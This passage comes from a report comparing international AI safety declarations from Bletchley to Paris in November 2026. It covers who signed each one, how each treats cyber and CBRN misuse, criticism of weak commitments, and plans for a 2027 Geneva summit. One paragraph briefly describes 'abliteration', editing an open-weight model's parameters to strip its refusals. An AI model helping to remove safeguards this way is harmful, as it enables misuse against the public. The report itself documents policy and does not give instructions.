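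This is similar in structure to the UK's introduction of September 2023, but its wording is stronger than Bletchley's. It again includes the word "dangerous", which the drafters had removed in October 2023, and "CBRN" adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to biological ones. Unlike the ministers in Seoul, the signatories did not limit their concern to non-state actors.

The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Five of them had been at Bletchley. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and Amazon, which had made the Seoul commitments, are not on the list.

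The text and the list of supporters were still changing as governments published them. An earlier copy, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists only six countries, omitting the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also lists a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society organisations, which are absent from the Dutch list. The signatories of the Dutch version called for quick results on "verification", a word missing from the same sentence in the Canadian copy.

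Several of the commitments address criticisms made in 2023. At Bletchley, the governments had encouraged developers to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities, but had not extended this to their results. In Paris, the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also wanted better reporting of serious cyber incidents and failures of control, similar to what Ursula von der Leyen had proposed at the first summit. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, and promised whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns.

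The developers also acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including through "abliteration", which edits an open-weight model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, and Mistral AI, which publishes its own, signed the passage, perhaps because it also defends the benefits of open development. The passage does not require anyone to withhold a model.

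Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. The text supports the criticism. The signatories committed to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise, but they have nothing to comply with where an authority has no such standards. Developers would support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration contains no penalties.

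The table sets out how each text dealt with misuse and whether three of the most important governments signed it.

| Text | Treatment of cyber and biological misuse | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Special concern about "cybersecurity and biotechnology" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; no hacking | Yes | Yes | No |
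| Paris, February 2025 | None | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Hacking by AI systems themselves; no weapons | No | No | No |
| Paris, November 2026 | "Dangerous misuse", cyber and CBRN | No | Yes | No |

The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of these texts that names either field and that all three governments signed. They signed together again in New Delhi, but that text does not mention misuse. This suggests that governments have found it easier to be precise about misuse in smaller groups. It does not prove that China would reject stronger language, since China may not have been invited to every meeting and had called for action against terrorists who use AI in its own initiative of October 2023.

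### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates at a UN meeting in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Speaking there on behalf of about 40 countries, he named three threats: arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. Switzerland also wants developing countries to take a full part in AI, and it wants better links between rule-making, science and practical use.

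ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that in August the Swiss government chose Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out its plans, with a budget of nearly 6 million francs. Rösti's priorities are closer to those of the Paris summit in 2025 and the New Delhi summit than to the UK's. The British government may pursue its own priorities in another forum. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the November meeting that the UK wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.
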